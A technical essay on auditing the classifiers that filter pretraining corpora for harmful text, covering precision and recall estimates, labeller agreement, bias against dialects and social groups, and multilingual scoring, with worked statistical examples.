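The classifier put 4.7% of documents at level 3 or above. Its typical false positives were WHOIS lookups (records of who registered a web address), lists of piracy keywords, search-engine spam, source code, and safety data sheets (instructions for handling hazardous chemicals).

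The last column concerns exact levels, but a developer with a threshold of 3 needs to know what share of flagged documents belong at 3 or above. Of the documents scored 3, 15% stayed at 3 or higher. The published figures don't show whether the documents that Claude moved down from 4 or 5 landed at 3, which still counts as harmful, or below it. Precision could therefore be anywhere from about 10% in the worst case to about 38% in the best.

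Minder and colleagues could accept this because a false positive only adds a comment to a harmless document. If a developer instead deleted every document scored 3 or above, most of the deleted text would be harmless.

Some of the errors may be faults in the rubric. It gives a 5 to personal information disclosed without consent, and WHOIS records have often included the domain owner's name, address and phone number. A classifier that flags a page of these records is arguably following the rubric. It is also unclear whether Claude used the same rubric, so part of the gap could come from a difference in standards.

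The training method is probably another cause, though nobody has tested this. The hundredfold weight that Maini and colleagues put on unsafe examples favours recall over precision. That weight applied equally to every level above 0, so it doesn't explain on its own why a harmless page would get a 5 rather than a 1. But the toxic posts and comments in the training data probably made the high levels more common among the unsafe examples. Source code and data sheets may also have been unlike anything in that data. Training the same encoder without the extra weight and repeating the audit would show how much the weighting matters.

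The audit has two large gaps: its labels come from Claude, which is itself a model, and Minder and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. If Claude's labels are treated as correct, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.7% figure is 1.8% to 3.9%, so sampling error matters little. But the interval doesn't account for Claude's mistakes.

The second gap is that Minder and colleagues sampled nothing below level 3, so the audit can't measure recall, as they acknowledge. They say the classifier rarely underestimates severity among the documents it flags, since Claude gave a 5 to only 3 of the 1,000 documents that the classifier scored 3 or 4. That rate is low, but far more documents are scored 3 or 4 than 5. In a million documents, the 10,000 scored 5 would include about 270 severe ones, and the 37,000 scored 3 or 4 would include about 110 (assuming the sample reflects the mix of 3s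 and 4s). So nearly 30% of the severe documents flagged would have a score below 5.

If only 3 in 10,000 of the other 953,000 documents were severe, that would add another 286, and the threshold of 3 would miss 43% of all severe documents.

### How far labellers agree

Stranisci and colleagues compared the guardrails Qwen3Guard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard on about 308,000 sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, but Llama Guard's kappa was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. A list of sexual words that developers used to filter C4 agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard better than Llama Guard did, with a kappa of 0.50 for each.

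The low kappa between Llama Guard and MD-Judge mostly reflects that they flag different kinds of content, so Llama Guard isn't necessarily the worst of the three. Among sentences that none of the pretraining filters had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity. A higher kappa doesn't prove accuracy either, because two systems that both react to sexual words will both wrongly flag a sex-education page.

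The two students who judged 500 of the sentences agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72%. If both students removed sentences at the same rate, each would have removed about 17%, and only about 38% of the sentences removed by at least one student would have been removed by both.

The students answered a different question, and their sample had a high proportion of sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so we can't conclude from 0.46 and 0.60 that people agree less than guardrails do.

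Kappa also changes with the prevalence of harmful documents, even if the labellers' error rates stay the same. For example, two labellers might each catch 80% of harmful documents and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, making their mistakes independently.

| Share of documents that are harmful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 |

On the second set, their raw agreement is higher because nearly every document is harmless and they usually both label it harmless. Their kappa is lower because most of their flags are mistakes, and they rarely make the same ones. For the same reason, the 93.4% of tweets on which all three *HateDay* annotators agreed is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A kappa should always be reported with the prevalence in the sample and how the sample was chosen.

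### When people disagree for good reasons

A low kappa can mean that the labellers were careless, that the rubric was unclear, or that they understood both the rubric and the text and still disagreed. Kappa alone is not enough to tell which. The students' written reasons suggest that much of their disagreement was the last kind. They cited a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences and a slanted political framing as a reason to remove 17. One student worried that an advertisement for cannabis gummies was a "soft invitation" to take the drug, but someone else could reasonably keep it because a model should know what such products are called.

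A developer can tell these cases apart by asking labellers for their reasons and by having each labeller relabel some documents a few weeks later. A labeller who contradicts their own earlier labels needs a clearer rubric or more time. If two labellers are each consistent but still disagree, more training may only teach one of them to give the other's answer.

Sometimes the developer wants annotators to apply the guidelines uniformly. Tonneau and colleagues told their annotators to follow the guidelines strictly, and trained them on rounds of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. This makes labels consistent, but it doesn't show that the guidelines are right. For example, annotators would agree almost perfectly if the guidelines labeled every page that mentions a knife as harmful, but filtering on those labels would remove harmless recipes from the corpus.

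### Tuning a prompt against noisy labels

Developers often use kappa to decide whether a new version of a scoring prompt is better than the old one. Minder and colleagues describe this process in detail, although their judge, Kimi K2.5, decided whether generated first-person comments were good enough rather than scoring documents. Six co-authors had written 120 reviews of 83 comments, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked with them through about 50 revisions of the judge's prompt to bring its verdicts closer to theirs. Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with agreement on about 80% of verdicts.

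Running the same prompt again could change kappa by about 0.13, though, which is most of the total gain of 0.18. Minder and colleagues knew this, so they tested changes one at a time and ignored small movements. They also rejected edits that led to the right verdict for the wrong reason. These precautions help, but the highest of 50 noisy kappa measurements will still tend to overstate the true agreement.

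The sample was also small. If the 0.55 covers all 83 comments, its 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.74. The evidence for the improvement is stronger than this interval suggests, because the old and new prompts were tested on much the same comments, but reviewers were still adding and discussing reviews while the prompt changed. Minder and colleagues call the numbers illustrative.

A developer tuning a scoring prompt could run each version five times and compare the averages. It also helps to set aside some labelled documents at the start and use them only once, to test the final version.

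### An audit procedure

An audit of about 2,000 documents can reveal most of these problems before the full run. The developer first scores a large random sample of the corpus, say 1,000,000 documents, then draws documents from every score level, including 0, for people to label. Two labellers read each document without seeing its score, and the documents are in random order so that the labellers can't guess the score.

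Lawyers face much the same problem when they have to estimate how many of the relevant documents a search has found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, worked out the statistics for this case. If level $s$ has $N_s$ documents, and $r_s$ of the $n_s$ sampled ones are harmful, the estimated number of harmful documents at that level is

$$\hat{R}_s = N_s \frac{r_s}{n_s}.$$

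The sum of these over the flagged levels is $\hat{R}_1$, the sum over the remaining levels is $\hat{R}_0$, and the estimated recall is $\hat{R}_1 / (\hat{R}_1 + \hat{R}_0)$.

Here is an invented audit of the scorer from the start of this section, with all flagged levels combined in one row and all others in another.

| | Documents | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
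| Flagged | 65,000 | 400 | 98 | 15,925 |
| Not flagged | 935,000 | 1,600 | 7 | 4,091 |

The estimated recall is 15,925 out of 20,016, or 80%. Counting the harmful documents in the sample without weighting them would give 98 out of 105, or 93%.

The recall estimate rests largely on the seven harmful documents in the unflagged sample, so it needs an interval. Webber compared nine methods. The usual normal approximation did badly in conditions like those of a lawsuit, with a large collection and few relevant documents. Its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. The method he recommends reached 95%. It adds half a document to the harmful and harmless counts in each sample, simulates many plausible totals for the flagged and unflagged documents, and calculates the recall for each simulation. The following code is a slightly simplified version, which gives nearly the same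 answer when the sample is a small part of the corpus:

```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
flagged = 65_000 * rng.beta(98.5, 302.5, 1_000_000)
missed = 935_000 * rng.beta(7.5, 1593.5, 1_000_000)
print(np.quantile(flagged / (flagged + missed), [0.025, 0.975]))
```

The interval for recall runs from about 66% to 90%, which is wide for 2,000 labelled documents. A smaller audit can be misleading. If the developer had sampled only 200 unflagged documents, there would be a 42% chance of finding no harmful ones, and the estimated recall would then be 100%, although the interval would still extend below 60%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own systems by the estimate alone have an incentive to take small samples, because a small sample is less likely to include a document that the system missed.

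The split of 400 flagged and 1,600 unflagged documents follows his finding that the interval for recall is close to its narrowest when about 20% of the sample is flagged. A developer who cares more about precision should label more flagged documents. Among unflagged documents, it makes sense to sample level 2 more heavily than level 0, because harmful documents are probably more common just below the threshold. The weights correct for the imbalance. Level 0 still needs a substantial sample because it holds three quarters of the documents in a corpus like Dolma 3.

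The interval doesn't account for labelling mistakes, and even rare ones can change the recall estimate a lot. If the labellers wrongly marked 0.5% of the harmless documents in the unflagged sample as harmful, they would add about 8 documents to the 7 that really are harmful, and the estimated recall would drop from 80% to 64%. A third person should therefore check every document in that sample that either labeller called harmful. To save time, the developer can use a strong language model to label a much larger sample, but should compare its labels with human ones on part of that sample, including documents with low scores.

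The developer should also keep both original labels and the reasons for them, even after settling on a final label. The developer can then calculate recall twice, once counting a document as harmful only if both labellers said so, and once if either did. If the first figure is 85% and the second is 60%, retraining the scorer might not help much, because the developer hasn't yet decided which documents it should find.

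## Testing for bias against dialects and social groups

An audit of a whole corpus produces one false-positive rate, which can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 40% of harmless pages in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, but only 5% of other harmless pages. If one page in a thousand is in AAE, the overall false-positive rate is still only 5.04%. A random audit sample of 2,000 pages would contain about two in AAE, too few to reveal the problem.

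### How a scorer learns words instead of harm

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces this bias to two faults in the training data. One is annotation bias, in which crowdworkers who don't know AAE often misjudge it as toxic. The other is sampling bias, which occurs even when every label is right. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments.

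For example, suppose 10% of the comments in a training set are toxic, and "gay" appears in 5% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The word then multiplies the odds of toxicity by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9. A classifier that scores words separately will give "My gay cousin bakes bread" a 53% chance of being toxic before it counts the other words. That figure is correct for an average comment containing "gay" in this training set, but far too high for a web corpus full of wedding announcements and film reviews.

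A classifier that reads context can do better if its training data include enough harmless uses. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) discuss results from the HateCheck test suite, which includes harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". Four models got about 18% to 40% of these cases right, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary training text, which has plenty of swearing for emphasis but few slurs used in solidarity.

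The best-known evidence of annotation bias comes from Sap and colleagues (2019). According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary of that study, classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so at least part of the bias came from the labels. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

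Toxicity labels also depend on who does the labelling. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared annotators' toxicity ratings with their beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. On anti-Black language, Perspective API's scores were closer to these annotators' ratings than to those of other annotators.

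### The C4 blocklist

C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without this step. It estimated each page's dialect with a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which was trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they were sent from. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

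These dialect labels are uncertain because the model that assigned them was trained on tweets and may be inaccurate on web pages. It also classifies by vocabulary, so it might label a page as AAE partly because the page contains swear words that are on the blocklist. Some of the 42% could be spam or pornography that no AAE speaker wrote.

Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of removed pages that mentioned sexual orientation. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. So most of these pages were the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed many pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

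AAE makes up only 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus. Adding back the pages the blocklist removed would raise that only to about 0.11%, so the blocklist is not the main reason the share is so low. Any further loss matters more because there is so little AAE text.

### What filtered models lose

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, scored C4 with Perspective API to test how filtering affects a trained model. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the documents that scored at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

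Filtering increased the loss on every group's text, but more on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones, and more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about actors. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted that text better than text about European Americans (a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68), so filtering didn't just make difficult text harder to predict. Still, a model trained on a random 22% of C4 would help show how much of the increase comes from having less data of any kind.

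They also found that a biased classifier can mislead developers who use it to test the finished model. They prompted the most strongly filtered model with the beginnings of tweets and generated 25 continuations for each. Perspective API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the AAE prompts and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 samples for each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who saw only the automatic scores might conclude that the corpus needed more filtering.

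Xu and colleagues studied ways to make an already trained GPT-2 model less toxic, so their results are less direct evidence about corpus filtering. Of their four methods, the closest to filtering is further training on only harmless comments. Every method that changed the model's predictions worsened its predictions of harmless AAE tweets more than its predictions of white-aligned versions of the same tweets. Crowdworkers also rated the models' continuations of AAE prompts lower, especially for staying on topic.

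### The dialect check in Dolma

*Dolma* (2024) is a rare case of developers checking their filters for dialect bias. They ran their fastText toxicity classifier on Reddit comments in the English of different countries and plotted the distribution of the comments it labelled toxic. They also tested their language filter, which could remove a dialect by failing to recognise it as English. At their threshold of 0.5, the filter correctly identified as English every document in a collection of English from nine countries. C4 used a different language detector and a much stricter threshold of 0.99.

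The toxicity check is worth copying, but comparing countries is unlikely to reveal a bias against African American English, because it would make up only part of the American comments. The check also measures only how often the classifier flags each variety of English, not how many of those flags are wrong.

### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. They matched the names to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

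| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
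| Quality: resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality: resembles pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

They conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most. This is broadly right, although one of the classifiers, Perspective API, treated the groups almost equally. The quality filters removed more text associated with men than with women.

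The fastText classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, but it removed so little in total that women's share of the mentions of Westerners only fell from 20.6% to 20.5%. The second quality filter raised that share to 23.9%, so developers concerned about representation should check the quality filter as well as the harm filter.

The types of text removed may explain part of the gap. Among Western women, the most common occupation in the sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers was "pornographic actor", which was not among their five most common occupations overall. A filter that removes pornography will remove more mentions of women even if it makes no mistakes. The study had no labels for whether each removal was correct, and it covered only people notable enough to be in Wikidata.

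### The 2026 audit

Stranisci and colleagues also compared how often their four filters and three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning different groups. Four of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people (people whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth).

| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
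| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT, an encoder | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. This selection can create a gap by itself. Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 10 in every 1,000 sentences about each group, while the other filters flag another 11 about cisgender people and 3 about transgender people. The list would then have flagged 10 of the 21 selected sentences about cisgender people (48%) and 10 of the 13 about transgender people (77%). These percentages almost exactly match the published figures, even though the list flags both groups equally often. The guardrails' flags partly overlap with the Shutterstock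 list's, so the selection could raise the guardrails' rates too.

The true gap could also be larger than the published one. The audit's sample includes about 257,000 sentences that no filter flagged, and recalculating the rates with these sentences included would show whether the gap is larger.

The results for Central Americans are more extreme. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Llama Guard's rate for all other regions combined was 26.2%. A tiny sample can't explain these high rates. Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many sentences mention Central Americans, but there must be more than 400, because the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of them.

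Duplicates might explain these rates. The paper describes no step for removing them, and a few pornographic advertisements copied across hundreds of pages would produce rates like these. The confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they treat each sentence as independent. Anyone reusing these figures should first remove near-duplicates and count how many different websites the sentences come from.

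The two students who would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences judged each sentence without the rest of its page, so a sentence they kept might have come from a page they would have removed. The published keep rates suggest that the systems flag too much, but because each rate covers a whole system, they can't show whether the mistakes affect transgender people more than others.

### Unequal flag rates and unequal errors

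A developer could reply that some groups simply appear more often in abusive or pornographic text, so even a fair scorer would flag them more. This is a good objection to most of the figures above. The flag rate for a group depends on the prevalence $\pi$ of harm in text about the group, the scorer's recall $r$ and its false-positive rate $f$:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

In this invented example, the scorer flags groups B and C equally often, for different reasons.

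| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that are harmful | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | 5% | 5% | 11.1% |
| All documents flagged | 6.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Flagged documents that are harmless | 75% | 36% | 87% |

The scorer makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates for A and B, and B has more flags because more of its text is harmful. The scorer is biased against C. The last row shows why asking people which flagged documents they would keep isn't enough to test for bias. They would keep far more of A's flagged documents than of B's, although the scorer's error rates are the same for both.

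The scorer still removes 12.5% of the text about group B, and a developer may want to replace some of it with harmless text about B so that the model learns enough about the group. The solution for group C is a better scorer.

### Measuring errors by group

The most direct test is to label harmless and harmful documents from each group and calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates for each. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 harmless documents per group (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). If 0.11% of pages are in African American English (AAE), finding that many would mean searching about 390,000 random pages. A dialect model can narrow the search, but AAE speakers should check the documents it selects.

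People who know the dialect should also provide the harm labels. If the annotators misjudge AAE in the same way as those who labelled the training data, the test will count many of the scorer's mistakes as correct.

The harmful documents are necessary because a scorer that never flagged a group's text would have a false-positive rate of zero for that group. Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and misses often have the same cause, since a scorer that relies on particular words will flag harmless uses of those words and miss abuse that doesn't contain them. The Hatebase list, for example, flagged fewer transgender sentences than cisgender ones because it lacks slurs against transgender people, so it presumably misses much of the abuse aimed at them.

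### Testing with matched pairs

Matched pairs keep the subject matter the same. The developer takes a harmless text, changes only the group it mentions or the dialect it is written in, and scores both versions. "My gay cousin bakes bread" should get about the same score as "My tall cousin bakes bread". For dialect, Xu and colleagues used tweets that exist in both African American English (AAE) and white-aligned English.

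Suppose a developer scores 400 harmless texts, each written in both dialects. The scorer flags both versions of 10 texts, only the AAE version of 30, and only the white-aligned version of 6. The evidence about bias comes from the 36 texts whose two versions got different results. If dialect made no difference, these texts should split about evenly, and a split of 30 to 6 or worse would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

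The two versions in a pair must be equivalent. Replacing "Jews" with "Swedes" in a claim about who controls the banks turns a well-known antisemitic conspiracy theory into a strange remark, so a scorer should give them different scores. Translations into AAE can easily become caricatures unless an AAE speaker writes or checks them. Pairs also tend to be short, so a good result on them doesn't guarantee fair treatment of long pages. A developer who has the resources for both tests should run both, since labelled documents show how large the errors are in the corpus and pairs help explain them.

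### Remedies and their costs

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists. Without its blocklist, C4 would have only 8% more documents but 27% more tokens, because long pages are more likely to contain a listed word. But some of that text is pornography. About 31% of the removed documents were in largely sexual clusters, so a developer who wants to exclude those documents needs another scorer.

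A developer who trains a classifier can add harmless examples that contain identity terms. In the example of the gay cousin, raising the share of harmless comments that mention "gay" from 0.5% to 5% would remove the word's effect on the odds. This takes little work, but it helps only with the terms the developer thinks of. It may also lower accuracy on comments like those in the original data, where the word predicted abuse.

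Better labels address annotation bias at its source. Researchers can tell annotators a text's likely dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that this sometimes encourages annotators' own prejudices. Hiring annotators who speak the dialect avoids this problem but takes more time and money. The survey also describes a cheaper method in which GPT-3 converts AAE tweets into white-aligned English to help correct their labels. If the conversion loses nuance, the resulting labels could be wrong.

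Other methods change the training. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training, which trains a second network to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal representation and trains the classifier to make that prediction difficult. This can reduce bias even if some labels are wrong, but it may discard useful information along with the dialect. Xu and colleagues considered the best debiasing methods of the time "still far from perfect".

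These methods also need dialect labels for the training data. Both the adversarial method and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) rely on Blodgett and colleagues' work to identify AAE. If a developer uses the same dialect model to reduce the bias and to test the result, the test may miss AAE text that the model doesn't recognise.

The quickest remedy is to raise the threshold for text in AAE, which takes no retraining. But a higher threshold doesn't make the scorer any better at telling harmless AAE from harmful AAE, so the scorer also misses more of the harmful text, including abuse aimed at AAE speakers. The developer should measure recall again before adopting the new threshold.

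## Scoring text in many languages and cultures

A scorer that treats every dialect of English fairly can still fail in other languages, for at least three reasons that need different repairs.

A scorer may not understand the language of the text it rates. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, trained small models to rate the educational value of web pages in 35 European languages. The models did well in most languages but clearly worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the encoder they were built on had been trained on little text in those three.

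The same percentage cutoff may correspond to a different level of toxicity in each language. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss model, describes removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Suppose 1% of German pages and 8% of Polish pages are toxic (both numbers are invented). Even with a perfect scorer, this rule would delete four harmless German pages for every toxic one and keep three-eighths of the toxic Polish pages.

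A rubric's definition of harm may not fit the culture a text comes from. A Hindi marriage advertisement that politely asks for a bride of a particular caste contains no insult or threat, so a typical rubric written in English would give it the lowest toxicity score. Many Indians place such advertisements, but many others consider them discriminatory.

### Translation, shared encoders and separate classifiers

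A developer can translate the text into English and use an English scorer, but this takes too much compute for most corpora, and a translator may turn a slur into a neutral word. Ali and colleagues translated only 511 test pages, using DeepL for 22 languages and GPT-4o for the other 13. They still had to discard some of GPT-4o's output because it was in the wrong language, and delete introductory remarks it had added. Translation is more useful for inspecting a small sample. To help with such inspection, Idahl and colleagues had their annotator write a one-sentence English summary of every document.

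Ali and colleagues wrote their prompt in English and asked for answers in English, because models often understand a language that they can't write well. Most of the models they tested were about equally accurate in all 35 languages. They didn't test translated prompts, so the results show that English prompts work, but not whether they work better than translated ones. Translating a rubric also doesn't change its norms, so if the English version counts wine as slightly unsafe, the French version will too.

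A third option is to use one multilingual encoder for all languages. Developers train such encoders to give a text and its translation nearly the same vector, so a scoring layer trained on Spanish pages can also work on Thai ones. Ali and colleagues kept their encoder fixed and trained only a small network on top. The network ranked translated pages about as well in Arabic, Thai and Chinese as in the European languages, although they had trained it on none of those three.

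Training a separate classifier for each language requires more labels, and the gain in accuracy seems to be small. Ali and colleagues found that networks trained on all 35 languages did only slightly worse than networks trained on just the language being tested. The Hindi encoder that Fatimah and colleagues chose scored only slightly higher than the multilingual alternative, with F1 scores of 0.47 versus 0.44 for toxicity and 0.49 versus 0.48 for educational value.

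The better argument for separate classifiers is that they can learn local labels. A single scoring layer on a shared encoder gives the Hindi marriage advertisement about the same score as its English translation. Developers want similar scores across languages for a chemistry lesson, but not for a text that Indian and British readers would judge differently.

### How large multilingual corpora are scored

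Simple rules cover the most languages. FineWeb2, a web corpus that several of these projects start from, covers more than 1,800 languages and, according to Ali and colleagues, relies only on rules. Such rules can fail outside English. Idahl and colleagues point out that a filter that expects punctuation at the end of a sentence doesn't suit languages that don't use it, and that limits on word length make no sense for languages written without spaces.

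*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 30 trillion tokens that also relies mainly on rules. Its document score combines signals such as length, oddities in the text and the share of text in the expected language, so it measures whether a page is clean text, not whether it is harmful. The table compares this work with projects that train scorers.

| | Languages | Scorer | Who or what checked it |
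|---|---|---|---|
| Oepen and colleagues | Nearly 200 | Rules for clean text, plus a classifier of text types for 104 languages | Native or fluent speakers read samples of the corpus in 23 languages |
| Ali and colleagues | 35 | One encoder and scoring network for educational value | 15 people labelled English pages, which were then translated |
| *Apertus* | 9 for toxicity | One encoder, with a separate small network for each language | Held-out labels from the training datasets |
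| Idahl and colleagues | 57 | Small language models for 18 properties, including safety | Labels from Gemini 3 Pro |

The speakers in the first row read between 50 and 1,000 random documents per language and checked them for pornography, extraction errors, unnatural text and the wrong language. Pornography made up less than 2% of the documents in most languages. About 70% of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. Bosnian and Serbian are so similar that some of these labels are debatable, but a developer who calibrated a Bosnian threshold on this data would be using mostly Serbian text.

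*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes the previous version of the corpus. The text-type classifier had training labels in 16 languages and was also applied to others that its encoder supports, up to about 100.

For the human check in the second row, three people rated each of the 511 English pages from 0 to 5, after a pilot in which some annotators had misunderstood the written guidelines. At least two agreed on 78.5% of the pages, but on about 14% the highest and lowest ratings were three or more points apart. The pages were then machine-translated, so the check measures whether a scorer gives the Greek version of an English page the score that people gave the original. It doesn't measure how well the scorer judges a Greek exam paper or a page about a Greek village, as Ali and colleagues partly acknowledge in their limitations.

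They also trained models with 2 billion parameters on the selected text. When they kept only pages that three scoring networks each ranked above the 60th percentile, they had 4.8% more tokens than FineWeb2's rules left, and results on three benchmarks improved by an average of 4.3% across 13 languages. At the 70th percentile, results improved by 6.7% with 16% fewer tokens. This is good evidence that the scores are useful outside English, although the benchmarks were multilingual versions of English ones.

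The toxicity classifiers in *Apertus* don't all use the same definition of toxicity. Their labels cover bias by race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and disability, as well as violence and abuse, and a text counts as toxic if it scores above 0 on any of these. For Chinese, *Apertus* adds a second set of comments labelled for toxicity related to sexuality, so the Chinese classifier may treat more text about sexuality as toxic than the others do. The corpus covers 1,811 languages, and those outside the 20 largest have no toxicity filter.

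Idahl and colleagues compared FineWeb2 pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish. The amount of advertising and information density varied most across languages, while educational value was more uniform. They conclude that each language needs its own threshold. That follows if the annotator is stricter in some languages than in others. But they think the differences probably reflect what people publish in each language, and in that case a single threshold would be appropriate, since an advertising filter should remove more pages from a language with more advertising. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require labels from speakers of each language. If the 3,000-document test set has the same language mix as the training data, it has only about 35 documents for each language other than English.

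### LilMoo, a Hindi example

Fatimah and colleagues built their Hindi classifiers, trained on ratings from Qwen2.5-32B, to prepare the data for LilMoo, a Hindi model with about 0.6 billion parameters. These are the results for the better encoder on 20,000 held-out documents:

| | Educational value | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five levels | 72% | 70% |
| F1, averaged over the five levels | 0.49 | 0.47 |
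| Accuracy, two groups | 91.3% | 89.6% |
| F1, averaged over the two groups | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The two groups are 3 and above against the rest for educational value, and 4 and above against the rest for toxicity.

The 89.6% for toxicity is hard to interpret. Let $t$ be the share of test documents that the classifier correctly flagged as toxic. The errors come to 0.104 of the test set and the correct answers to 0.896, so the average F1 is

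$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2t}{2t + 0.104} + \frac{2(0.896 - t)}{2(0.896 - t) + 0.104}\right) = 0.74,$$

and the plausible solution is $t \approx 0.06$. So the classifier correctly flagged about 6% of the test documents, yet it flagged only 0.6% of the finished corpus. The test set must contain far more toxic text than the corpus, even though Fatimah and colleagues describe the labelled sample as random. Perhaps they balanced the test set or changed how they turned the classifier's output into levels. Either way, the accuracy doesn't carry over to the corpus. Between 6% and 17% of the test documents had toxic labels, so a scorer that never flagged anything would have been right on 83% to 94% of them.

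The test labels also come from Qwen, and the account of the classifiers describes no check by Hindi speakers. Qwen's prompt was in English, with the Portuguese word "Texto" where the document goes. The same project made Portuguese models, so it probably reused the prompt. This is harmless in itself, but it suggests that nobody wrote the rubric with India in mind. The toxicity levels mention insults, threats, stereotypes and hate speech, but not caste, religion or alcohol. Qwen might well recognise a caste slur as "demeaning or aggressive language targeting individuals or groups" and give it a 4, but it would probably give the marriage advertisement a 1.

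Fatimah and colleagues kept the flagged documents as a separate subset instead of deleting them, so a few Hindi speakers could read a random 200 and estimate the precision, which the paper does not establish.

### Agreeing on values in nine languages

Scharfbillig and colleagues closely trained and supervised the annotators of the *ValuesML* corpus. All the annotators started with the same text, a 2022 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, and each language group discussed the results. Every week, the group leaders then entered difficult passages in a shared spreadsheet, settled them with the central team and added the decisions to the guidelines. Each group also met every two weeks. After about four months, the team measured agreement between annotators to see who needed more training.

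Even with training and meetings, agreement varied widely between languages. For the ten basic values, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the Greek annotators and 0.69 among the French, but only 0.41 for English and Dutch and 0.37 for German. The other four languages, Bulgarian, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish, fell between 0.46 and 0.61. Alpha stayed about the same within each group throughout the project, so the meetings don't seem to have raised it. They may have kept it from falling, or the initial training may already have produced most of the agreement.

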